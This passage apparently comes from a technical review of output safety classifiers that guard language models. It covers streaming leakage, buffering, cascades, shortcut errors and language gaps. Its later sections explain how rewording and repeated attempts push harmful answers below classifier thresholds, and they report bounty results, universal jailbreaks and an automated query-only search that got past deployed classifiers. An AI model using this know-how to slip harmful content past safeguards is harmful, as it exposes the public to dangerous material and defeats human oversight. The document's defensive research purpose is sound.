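That percentage may make the output classifier look better than it is, because the 10,000 attempts include those that the input classifier stopped before any answer appeared. If the output classifier made 2,000 of the blocks, 5.9% of those came too late. For the whole system, adding the 117 late cuts to the 330 attempts that were never blocked raises the upper limit on attempts that yielded harmful text by about a third, from 3.3% to 4.5%.

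Other tests don't consider how late the classifier stops an answer. When Cunningham and colleagues measured how many attacks got past their probes, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success rate.

The test in *Constitutional Classifiers* also assumes that the text stops at the flagged token. During red-teaming of an earlier version, one participant appeared to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The classifier had worked, but the researchers found a bug in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag. An operator should therefore measure leakage by the text that reaches the user's screen, including any text shown while the score is being computed.

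Results that show very early detection need careful interpretation. *PGuard* reports that, of the harmful answers its classifiers caught, they flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences. Neither figure measures how soon the classifier reacted after an answer turned harmful. According to *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), most harmful answers in existing data turn harmful near the start, so they hardly test whether a classifier can leave a safe opening unflagged and then flag the harm that follows. A classifier that judged only the prompt could score very well on both measures.

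HaloGuard's first version did something close to this. On answers that turned harmful midway, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm began. Further training on matched pairs corrected much of the fault, but the released model averages the old and new weights. In an earlier round of this work, Lenin and colleagues found that using the new weights alone raised detection of harm that begins midway from 47.6% to 72.6%, but lowered average F1 on the benchmarks from 81.0% to 76.3%. They suggest giving the new weights a larger share of the average where catching harm early matters more than overall F1. That seems right for the most dangerous subjects, although the test for harm that begins midway favours the new weights because it came from the same generator as their training data.

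### Holding back a short buffer

For operators who can't tolerate any leakage on the most severe harms, Lenin and colleagues advise holding back a short buffer of text before displaying it. With a 16-token buffer, the user sees none of the harmful text if the classifier flags it within 16 tokens of its onset. At 50 tokens a second, this delays the first word by 0.32 seconds, and the text then appears at its normal speed.

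To choose the buffer length, the operator needs to measure how many tokens pass between the onset and the flag in test answers with known onsets. The average is a poor guide because the slowest flags cause the leaks. If 90% of flags come within 8 tokens and 99% within 40, a 40-token buffer delays the text by 0.8 seconds, and 1% of flagged answers still leak. A buffer also lets the system check very short answers in full before showing anything, but it can't stop harmful answers that the classifier never flags.

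SentGuard's buffer holds one sentence. While the language model writes the next sentence, the classifier checks all the text up to the end of the previous one. The user sees only sentences that have passed. Yu and colleagues simulated this with answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and with checks that took 36 ms each. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 ms per answer. When the model kept writing during the checks, at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, only the last check added a delay, of 36 ms. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk faster than the classifier can check one, so the delay rose to 102.5 ms. These figures leave out the wait before the user sees any text. At 40 tokens a second, a first chunk of ten tokens takes 250 ms to write and another 36 ms to check.

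### Cascades

A buffer also gives the system time to consult a slower, more accurate classifier. In Cunningham and colleagues' production cascade, a linear probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

The final score gives the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and the second classifier's a weight of 0.45, whereas in an ordinary cascade the second classifier would decide alone. The higher the probe's score, the lower the classifier's must be for an exchange to go through. With a final threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to a score of 0.85 before the sigmoid, the classifier's score must be below −1.8 if the probe's is 3, and below −4.2 if the probe's is 5.

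Because the second classifier sees only what the probe sends it, the first threshold limits the recall of the whole system:

recall = share of harmful answers escalated × share of those that the second stage blocks

If the probe escalates 950 of 1,000 harmful answers and the second stage blocks 90% of those, the system stops 855. Even a perfect second stage would stop only 950, because the other 50 never reach it. The probe's threshold also limits how early the system can act, since the second stage can't flag an answer before the probe escalates it. The probe's threshold should therefore be low, and the second stage's threshold should control false alarms. If the second stage clears an answer, the probe should keep scoring it, because the text may turn harmful later.

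*PGuard* shows the same limit in practice. Adding a reasoning guard as a second stage raised the average score on jailbreak data from 95.2% to 96.7%, entirely through better precision. On answers from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the first stage escalated 0.215% and the second reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. The 0.215% figure is a poor basis for planning capacity, because PGuard's smaller versions flagged between 4.4% and 5.4% of answers from the real conversations in WildChat, close to the rate at which Anthropic's probe escalates traffic.

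The cost of a cascade per exchange is roughly

cost = c1 + e × c2

where c1 and c2 are the costs of the two stages and e is the share escalated. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first stage was a separate model about a third as expensive as the second, and it escalated about 10%. Counting c2 as 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Escalating less could never have made the system more than three times cheaper than running the second stage on everything. A probe removes this limit because c1 is almost zero. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, the total is about 0.055, or one eighteenth of the cost of the second stage alone.

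| System | Computation, relative to the older pair of classifiers |
|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 |
| First cascade, two separate models | 27.8 |
| Production cascade, probe first | 3.5 |

The production system therefore needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Part of this saving comes from the newer second-stage classifier, which has a more efficient pipeline. Cunningham and colleagues report that this classifier on its own needs about three times less computation than the old exchange classifier. The cascade with its probe accounts for the remaining factor of about 14, much more than the first cascade achieved.

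Running a probe in a real serving system also adds more overhead than the probe's arithmetic alone, because moving activations and reporting scores can delay the language model. On a 122-billion-parameter model, the simplest PGuard probe reduced token throughput by 2.4% before optimisation and 0.8% afterwards. Much of the improvement came from reporting scores only at selected tokens.

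## Missed subtle harm and false alarms on harmless answers

Output classifiers make many mistakes even on answers that weren't written to deceive them. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products produce a poisonous gas when mixed, and the language model names them and advises keeping them apart. A classifier may flag this answer because it mentions dangerous chemicals, yet pass a cheerful list of bathroom cleaning tips that includes mixing the same products. Some words and topics appear mostly in harmful answers in the training data, so a classifier can lower its training loss by learning to detect them instead of the harm. Researchers call this a shortcut. It leads the classifier to flag harmless answers that contain those words or topics and miss harmful answers that don't.

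### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

Harmful answers mostly follow harmful prompts, so a classifier can learn to judge the prompt rather than the answer. Liu and colleagues tested for this by taking 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardTest, a public test set, and replacing every answer with a single space.

| Classifier | Average probability of "safe" after safe prompts | After unsafe prompts |
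|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

A blank answer is harmless whatever the question, so every figure should be close to 100%. But a blank answer is an unusual input, and a classifier may rely on the prompt when it has no answer to read, even if it doesn't in normal use. Lek and colleagues ran a fairer test, attaching the same real, safe answer to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised Llama Guard 3's average harm probability by 20.6 percentage points, less than half of the 46.5-point gap in the blank test. The text of the answer evidently reduces the effect of the prompt but doesn't eliminate it.

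In the same test, the share of safe answers flagged rose by 20.8 points for Llama Guard 3, 14.0 for Granite Guardian and 13.2 for Llama Guard 4, compared with 6 for LLaDA-Guard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma's share did not rise, but a classifier that flags almost nothing would get the same result, and two of the three ShieldGemma models had an F1 below 30% on BeaverTails. NemoGuard's result is more convincing because its share rose by only 0.4 points and its F1 on BeaverTails was 77.1%.

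Matched pairs also reveal missed harmful answers, which tests with only safe answers cannot. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of 332 pairs and never flagged only the safe one. Lenin and colleagues conclude that it was judging the prompt, which both answers share. This is nearly right, but a classifier that ignored the answers would have given both answers in every pair the same verdict. The answer must have moved the score in the correct direction, but usually too little to change the verdict.

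The timing of the flags also suggests that the prompt contributes to false alarms. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0, 37.4% of the false alarms came within the first three tokens of the answer. At the first token, when the classifier had seen almost nothing except the prompt, the average harm probability was 0.59 for harmless answers that it flagged at some point and 0.24 for those it never flagged.

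A classifier can score well on ordinary test sets by using this shortcut. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that the prompt alone can strongly predict an answer's label on a complete public dataset. On prompts that had both a safe and a harmful answer, prediction from the prompt fell to near chance.

Mishra and colleagues found something similar when they withheld the answers from five classifiers that they had trained on complete exchanges. Four of the five still reached an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54 without the answers, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 with them. Flagging everything would have given about 0.07, because only 3.6% of the answers were harmful. The fifth, a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, had an AUPRC of 0.885 with the answers and 0.052 without them. The same training data can therefore produce classifiers that depend on the prompt to very different degrees,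 and a developer can't tell from an F1 score on an ordinary test set how much a classifier depends on it.

### Harmless answers with alarming words

Some false alarms come from a single word. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 flagged answers that used "crack" for a pastry, "coke" for the drink, "shoot" for photography or "kill" in "kill the lights". Lenin and colleagues distinguish these from false alarms on answers that are close to a policy boundary, such as an explanation of a software flaw for people who need to fix it. The two kinds need different training data: ordinary answers with innocent uses of alarming words for the first, and harmless answers about dangerous subjects, at several levels of detail, for the second.

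Most measurements of these word-based errors use prompts, but the results probably apply to answers too, because the same guard models often judge both. Lek and colleagues tested guard models on harmless questions from PHTest, a collection of prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5.2% of them, the largest Qwen3Guard 19.8%, WildGuard 23.0% and the smallest Granite Guardian 72.1%.

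In tests on harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to override a model's instructions, Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word, 5.3% with two and 10.6% with three. The effect of these words seems to add up even when the sentence as a whole is harmless. Moving the phrase about credit card details within a question could also reverse some guard models' verdicts.

Liu and colleagues found an even simpler trigger, the single word "unsafe". Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the whole prompt was a space, but 18.2% when it was "unsafe". This may exaggerate the problem, since "unsafe" is also the label that Llama Guard writes for harmful text, and the model may partly be copying the word.

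Doctors, nurses and security engineers use alarming words every day, so a classifier's false alarm rate can be modest on average but high for them. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, a 2026 benchmark of medical questions, a small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions and the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. Both blocked more than 98% of the harmful ones, so Llama Guard's extra false alarms came with little or no extra protection.

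Classifiers also miss harmful content because they depend on wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged only 26% of a set of harmful requests. Shifting its internal activations in the direction that separates blunt from soft wording raised this to 91%, while random shifts of the same size raised it to at most 28%. The test covered only one guard model.

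### Harm without alarming words

Hu gives two examples about social groups, one harmful and one harmless. OLMo-2-7B did not flag the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which excludes people without using a slur. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless account of coming out to one's parents. Mistral also flagged the statement about disabled children, which would be consistent with a model that reacts to any mention of a group. Gemma-2-9B judged both correctly. Two examples can't establish how often these errors happen, and these were general-purpose models judging short texts. However, developers can easily write many such pairs to test their own classifier.

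Harmful advice is even harder to detect, because it can be polite, supportive and mostly sensible. *AERIC* (2026) compares classifiers on two datasets of this kind, Harmful Advice and DiaSafety. In DiaSafety's conversations, the danger often depends on context. The paper also describes a probe, itself called AERIC, that reads a language model's activations. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

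| Classifier | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| WildGuard | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, streaming version | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| AERIC probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Even the best of these would be a weak basis for blocking answers. The AERIC probe's lead over Qwen3Guard is also uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap on both sets.

Classifiers can also miss answers that help with everyday wrongdoing. Lenin and colleagues sorted HaloGuard's errors and found one group of answers that subtly helped with property crime, invasions of privacy or drugs. For example, an answer that explains how to read a partner's private messages may contain only ordinary instructions for using a phone.

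Some subtly harmful answers follow innocent prompts, so a classifier that relies on the prompt is especially likely to miss them. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) graded the severity of harm in prompts and answers and found 40 answers that were more severe than their prompts, including 32 whose prompts had severity 0. Reviewing only answers to prompts with severity above 0 would have caught 77.3% of the harmful answers but none of these 32. The consequences would have been limited in this collection, because 29 of the 32 reached only severity 1 and every answer at severity 3 followed a prompt with severity above 0.

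Mild harm may make up a growing share of what output classifiers have to catch. OpenAI trained models to give the safest useful answer instead of either complying or refusing, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. Test answers often come from models with reduced safety training, which tend to give blatantly harmful instructions, so recall on those answers probably overstates how much harm a classifier will catch from a well-trained assistant.

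Answers that refuse and then comply are hard to classify for a different reason. HaloGuard's first training corpus contained 94,455 answers that refused outright and 33,431 that mixed refusal with compliance, so at least 74% of the answers containing a refusal were harmless. An opening such as "I can't help with that" was therefore good evidence of safety in training, and a classifier that gives it too much weight will miss harmful instructions that follow.

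Harm can also appear late in a long answer. Lenin and colleagues describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer gives, several paragraphs in, a method for making the poison. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and for longer ones it scores one window at the start and another at the end. The two windows cover at most about 4,100 tokens, so about 1,900 tokens in the middle of a 6,000-token answer get no score. Classifiers that give one verdict at the end of the text can instead miss harm that comes early. Lek and colleagues placed a harmful passage at different points in long prompts, and several guard models missed it more often when it came early and a lot of filler followed.

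Other misses come from the classifier's policy. HaloGuard's constitution treats a rude answer as safe if it doesn't help anyone do harm. More training on the same labels won't make a classifier catch harm that its policy permits, so operators should compare the classifier's policy with their own before looking at error rates.

Average recall can be low even when flags are usually correct. On social media content, *Poly-Guard* (2025) found an average precision of 70.1% and a recall of 47.9% across the guard models it tested, and reported that they often fail on nuanced or borderline cases. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 30.1% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest, about 85 of 282, compared with 6.4% in XSTest-Response. Some of the WildGuardTest prompts are jailbreaks, so some of these misses involved an attacker. But the attack mainly disguises the request, and HaloGuard 1.0 had an F1 of 95.9% on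 the benchmark's prompts, while HaloGuard 2.0 had an F1 of only 71.9% on the answers.

### Differences between languages

The test set for the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 contains the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, which makes comparisons between languages unusually clean.

| Language | False alarm rate | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 87.1% |
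| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% | 85.5% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% | 83.1% |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% | 82.7% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 73.9% |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 64.2% |

About 16.6% of the answers, or 284 per language, are harmful, so the classifier missed about 13 in English and 63 in Hindi. The rates imply that about 80% of its flags were correct in English and 55% in Hindi. Both kinds of error are more common in Hindi, and a separate threshold for Hindi could reduce one only by increasing the other. Poor translations may account for part of the gap, because a mistranslated answer can lose the detail that made it harmful.

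The English figures also call for caution. The test set draws partly on the same collection as WildGuardTest, on which the English version of HaloGuard had a miss rate of 30.1%. The multilingual version's training data came from a closely related source, and Lenin and colleagues based its corrective data on its failures in this benchmark. The 4.6% miss rate therefore probably reflects the similarity between the training and test data more than performance on English answers in general.

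Translated tests also leave out much of what makes a language hard to moderate. In *TWGuard* (2026), a study of Taiwanese Mandarin, Llama Guard 3 often missed implicit hate, indirect sexual language and local slang. One text implied, without calling for violence, that a protected group should disappear, and another used an unusual local spelling for sexual intercourse. Translations of English conversations are unlikely to contain such expressions, so a good average score for Chinese may not hold for users in Taiwan. HaloGuard only partly covers messages that mix Hindi and English, because each of its training texts is in a single language.

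The prompt shortcut could be another problem for the multilingual version. Its non-English data has no onset labels, so every token of a harmful answer counts as harmful, as in nearly all of the English data that produced the shortcut. Many of the prompts have several answers, which should help, but the published matched-pair results cover only the English version.

### Why a new threshold can't repair a wrong ranking

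Suppose a classifier gives these scores to four answers about mixing two cleaning products. The harmful answers recommend it, and the safe ones warn against it.

| Prompt | Score of harmful answer | Score of safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which cleaning products make a poisonous gas? | 5 | 4 |
| How do I get my bathroom really clean? | 1 | 0 |

The harmful answer scores higher than the safe one for both prompts, but the alarming first prompt adds four points to the score of any answer to it. A threshold of 4.5 misses the harmful answer to the second prompt, while a threshold of 0.5 catches it but also flags the safe answer to the first. No threshold separates the harmful answers from the safe ones, because any threshold low enough to catch the harmful answer that scores 1 also flags the safe answer that scores 4.

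Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope and the base-rate correction all keep the four scores in the same order, so they can't help either. A separate threshold for each prompt would work, but the operator would have to know how many points each prompt had added.

If the scores of harmful and harmless answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, Qwen3Guard's AUROC of 0.68 on DiaSafety means that catching 90% of the harmful answers would require flagging about 73% of the harmless ones. If at most 1% of the harmless answers could be flagged, it would catch only about 5% of the harmful ones. ShieldGemma's AUROC of 0.37 on Harmful Advice means that safe answers usually scored higher than harmful ones. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.63 but would ruin its results on blatant harm, which it ranks well.

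A poor F1 does not by itself show that the ranking is wrong, as the smallest ShieldGemma's results on SafeRLHF showed earlier. The developer can tell a wrong ranking from a badly chosen threshold by checking matched pairs and the AUROC for each kind of harm.

### Correcting the shortcut with matched answers

Adding harmless examples to the training data can reduce false alarms, but it can also make the classifier miss more harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding similar harmful ones. The false alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points. They believe the classifier had started to treat all answers on the same subjects as safe. The relabelling had much the same effect as raising the threshold for those subjects.

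Kadadekar's results show the same difficulty in a simpler classifier. It scored answers by how similar their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were to the average embedding of known safe answers. On prompts with both safe and harmful answers, this gave an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.55. Using the difference between the safe and harmful averages instead raised the AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.74. Safe examples alone don't show which features distinguish safe text from harmful text about the same thing.

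Lenin and colleagues next paired safe and harmful answers to the same prompts, but the safe answers came from a different language model than the harmful ones. The share of matched pairs that the classifier got right rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise each model's writing style. A developer who relied on the matched-pair test alone would have thought the problem was solved.

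Style can reveal the label even without such a mistake. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of labelled answers, Kadadekar reached an AUROC of 0.60 from answer length alone and 0.64 from twelve surface features such as punctuation and lists. Matching the prompts removes only one shortcut, so the two answers should also be similar in length and vocabulary.

The final corrective corpus, which contains 106,043 answers, followed stricter rules. For every safe answer, the same generator also wrote a harmful answer to the same prompt, with similar words and length. A separate judge model checked both labels. Where a harmful answer begins with harmless text, the generator wrote the opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the developers knew exactly where the harm began.

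*AERIC* uses matched answers more directly, through a loss that compares the two scores:

loss = max(0, 1 − score of harmful answer + score of safe answer)

If the harmful answer scores 0.4 and the safe one 0.1, the loss is 0.7. The loss falls to zero once the harmful answer scores at least 1 point higher than the safe one. If an alarming prompt adds four points to both scores, their difference doesn't change, so responding to the prompt alone doesn't reduce the loss. This loss trains only one of the three parts of AERIC's score, and the published comparison with Qwen3Guard doesn't isolate its contribution.

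In an earlier round, further training on the corrective corpus alone lowered HaloGuard's average F1 from 72.8% to 69.1%, and retraining from scratch on both corpora gave 70.7%. Lenin and colleagues explain that the further-trained model relied less on the prompt and on single words, but its scores had become compressed, so no single threshold separated harmful from harmless answers as well as before.

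They then averaged each weight of the original model with the corresponding weight of the corrected one. For a linear classifier, this would be the same as averaging the two models' scores. In a deep network it is only an approximation, but it tends to work when one model started from the other, as here. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than either of the two. In the final round, it had an average F1 of 83.6%, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912.

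| Benchmark | False alarm rate, before → after | Miss rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0% → 0.0% | 15.5% → 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 28.5% → 17.7% | 31.2% → 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 26.0% → 18.3% | 32.5% → 19.4% |
| XSTest-Response | 14.1% → 5.4% | 14.1% → 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.7% → 27.0% | 23.9% → 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 14.1% → 4.9% | 28.7% → 30.1% |

On SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and XSTest-Response, both error rates fell clearly. Moving a threshold can't lower both, so the ranking must have improved. On HarmBench, the miss rate fell by more than half, and there were no false alarms before or after. On Aegis 2.0, the gain was almost entirely in recall, and the false alarm rate is still 27%. On WildGuardTest, the false alarm rate fell by about two thirds, but the classifier missed slightly more harmful answers, so its largest weakness there remains uncorrected. All these gains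 are probably somewhat overstated, since errors on these benchmarks influenced the corrective corpus.

Averaging also restored some of the original fault. The averaged model caught much less of the harm that begins midway through an answer than the corrected model did alone. Lenin and colleagues have not published a matched-pair result for the released model, so it is unclear how much that model still relies on the prompt. An operator can measure this with a few hundred pairs based on its own users' questions, provided the same generator writes both answers in each pair. Preferably, that generator should not be the one that wrote HaloGuard's training data.

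## Content written to evade the classifier

The classifiers above missed harmful answers that nobody had designed to get past them. An attacker can evade a classifier more often by trying many wordings and keeping one that the system lets through. When an operator sets a threshold on past data, the measured miss rate applies only to harmful answers like those in the data. The attacker's answers are different because they were chosen, after the threshold was fixed, for getting past the classifier. The conformal guarantees described earlier also fail, because an attacker looks for answers that rank near the bottom.

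### The margin between a score and the threshold

Suppose a harmful answer has a score of 6, which corresponds to a harm probability of 0.9975. The threshold is a probability of 0.9, or a score of 2.2, so the system blocks the answer with a margin of 3.8 points. If someone gets the model to write the same dangerous content in a way that lowers the score by slightly more than 3.8 points, the answer passes.

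If rewording a harmful answer lowers its score by 8 points, from 6 to −2, the reported harm probability is only 0.12. That may be correct for ordinary traffic, where about 12% of the answers with this score might be harmful, but nearly all the answers that people reworked until they passed are harmful. Fitting a new temperature or offset doesn't solve this, because the disguised answers now have the same scores as many harmless ones.

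Attackers also benefit from trying repeatedly. Suppose each new wording changes the score by a random amount, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance of a drop of more than 3.8 points is then 0.56%. The classifier would stop 99.4% of single attempts, but someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99.6% chance of getting at least one through.

The next table shows how much a lower threshold helps under this assumption. The false alarm rates come from the invented set of 1,000 answers used earlier.

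| Threshold | Drop in score needed | Average attempts per success | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 180 | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 3,400 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 32,000 | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 400,000 | 15.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the attacker's work almost 180 times longer, but it also makes the system flag more than 12 times as many harmless answers. The real gain is probably much smaller, because attackers don't change their wording at random. If they keep each change that helps and build on it, they need far fewer attempts than the table shows.

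Some operators accept the false alarms that a low threshold causes. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable in that field, and it expects them to keep blocking some benign and borderline uses. An operator can also exempt the users most affected by a low threshold. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic describes giving some users access without these classifiers after manually checking their organisation, compliance with its policies and information security.

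### Disguise, context and the quality of the answer

Attackers mostly disguise the wording so that dangerous content looks harmless, spread the content over a long context so that no single part looks dangerous, or do both.

An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt, helps against both disguised answers and requests scattered over a long prompt. The prompt often has to explain the disguise for the language model to use it, and the classifier reads the same explanation. When a request is scattered, the model tends to put the pieces together as it answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often become detectable at that point, even if the prompt alone looked harmless.

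Seeing the same text as the guarded model is of little use to a classifier that can't decode it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some disguises that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic built the second stage of its production cascade from Haiku 4.5, so the guarded model may sometimes be better at decoding an exchange than the classifier is. Training can partly compensate by teaching the classifier to flag unreadable text as suspicious.

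A probe has less of this problem because it reads the activations of the model that interpreted the request. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation for why monitors of internal activations can be harder to bypass than text filters. They advise developers to use text filters only as one layer among several.

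Disguise can also make the answer worse, because the model has to keep up the disguise while it works on the problem. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without disguise, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Random guessing would score 25%, so the second attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over chance.

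Defenders can't count on attacks making a model's answers much less accurate, because stronger models lose less accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 attacks on five biology and science benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it was allowed to reason at length. Under one automated attack, Opus 4.6 lost about 2%. When used against the three Claude models that the classifiers guard, that attack got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful prompts past the latest deployed classifier. Most of the other attacks hardly ever got past it, and the model lost about a third of its accuracy under some of those that often did.

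The benchmarks all use multiple-choice questions, which may understate the loss on longer work. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model carries out a series of steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without harmlessness training lost 40% on average. Even so, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe to release. The result for the automated attack seems enough to justify that recommendation.

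### What paid attackers found

Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties for attacks on four successive systems. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers considered a system to have failed seriously if an attack obtained answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

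| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals are not in the paper. They treat the failures as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare, independent events, and they all overlap. If the production system were as weak as the older pair, it would still have had at most one of their 14 combined failures about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. That is fair evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but it is too weak to rank them. The intervals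 are probably too narrow, because one skilled participant may find several related attacks.

The tests also differed in other ways. The two older systems guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Opus 4, and the production system guarded Sonnet 4.5. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have helped them. They also raised the top bounty to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have led participants to submit fewer of their partial successes.

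The hours that participants reported follow the same pattern as the counts. Four attacks on the older pair got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours of work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme got all eight answered by the production system in about 1,700 hours.

But the result of five failures in 569,000 attempts depends as much on who took part in the bounty programme as on the two-stage cascade. No participant found a jailbreak that drew answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues state that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, which work on most questions in a field, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

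*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to break its prototype classifiers and submitted 113 attacks. None of the attacks got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic, so we can conclude little about a system that people could use. The most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers.

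In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had deliberately left the classifiers unchanged, and an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would lack that grader, but the demonstration shows that an unchanged system can resist attacks for days and then fail several times in quick succession.

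### Tests by outsiders in 2026

Timm and colleagues combined 67 published and in-house techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them at random and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. In July 2026 they ran these attacks against complete systems, including the models' own safety training. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

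| System | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

The differences between companies are far too large to be chance, but a result of zero successes is harder to interpret. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, up to 0.3% of all such attacks could still work. Timm and colleagues estimate that there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 of them could work. Their automatic grading also missed 23.6% of real successes in a check against human labels. Most importantly, they left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which a fixed threshold handles worst.

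*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an automated search that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The search relied only on whether each query was blocked, so hiding the scores from users would not have stopped it. It took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and cost a few hundred dollars for each. The first figure is close to the 695,000 attempts that all the bounty participants together made against the older pair of classifiers.

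Both companies have since developed countermeasures against the attack. The institute says an expert needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Defences have also become harder to break by hand. According to Computer Weekly, the institute could bypass every system it tested, but the time it took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

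Outsiders and developers don't always agree on what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was real. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 according to SecurityBrief UK. The company says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1, but that doesn't tell us how many milder ones there are.

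### Training on attacks

The first remedy is to put disguised examples into the training data. The first Constitutional Classifiers were trained on known techniques and on attacks that a language model wrote. In a test using techniques absent from the training data, the guarded model blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. This comparison shows the value of having classifiers at all, but a separate experiment gives better evidence for the training data. With the false alarm rate held fixed, recall generally rose as the researchers added more examples and more kinds of disguise. The training data also needs disguised harmless examples, for the same reason that HaloGuard 1.0 needed translated ones.

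The second remedy is to retrain on attacks that succeeded. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a weekly cycle for a prompt classifier. Outside participants attack a guarded system for four days, and the developers spend the next three retraining the classifier on the attacks that worked. The routine is sensible, but the developers have not yet published figures showing whether each new version is harder to break than the last.

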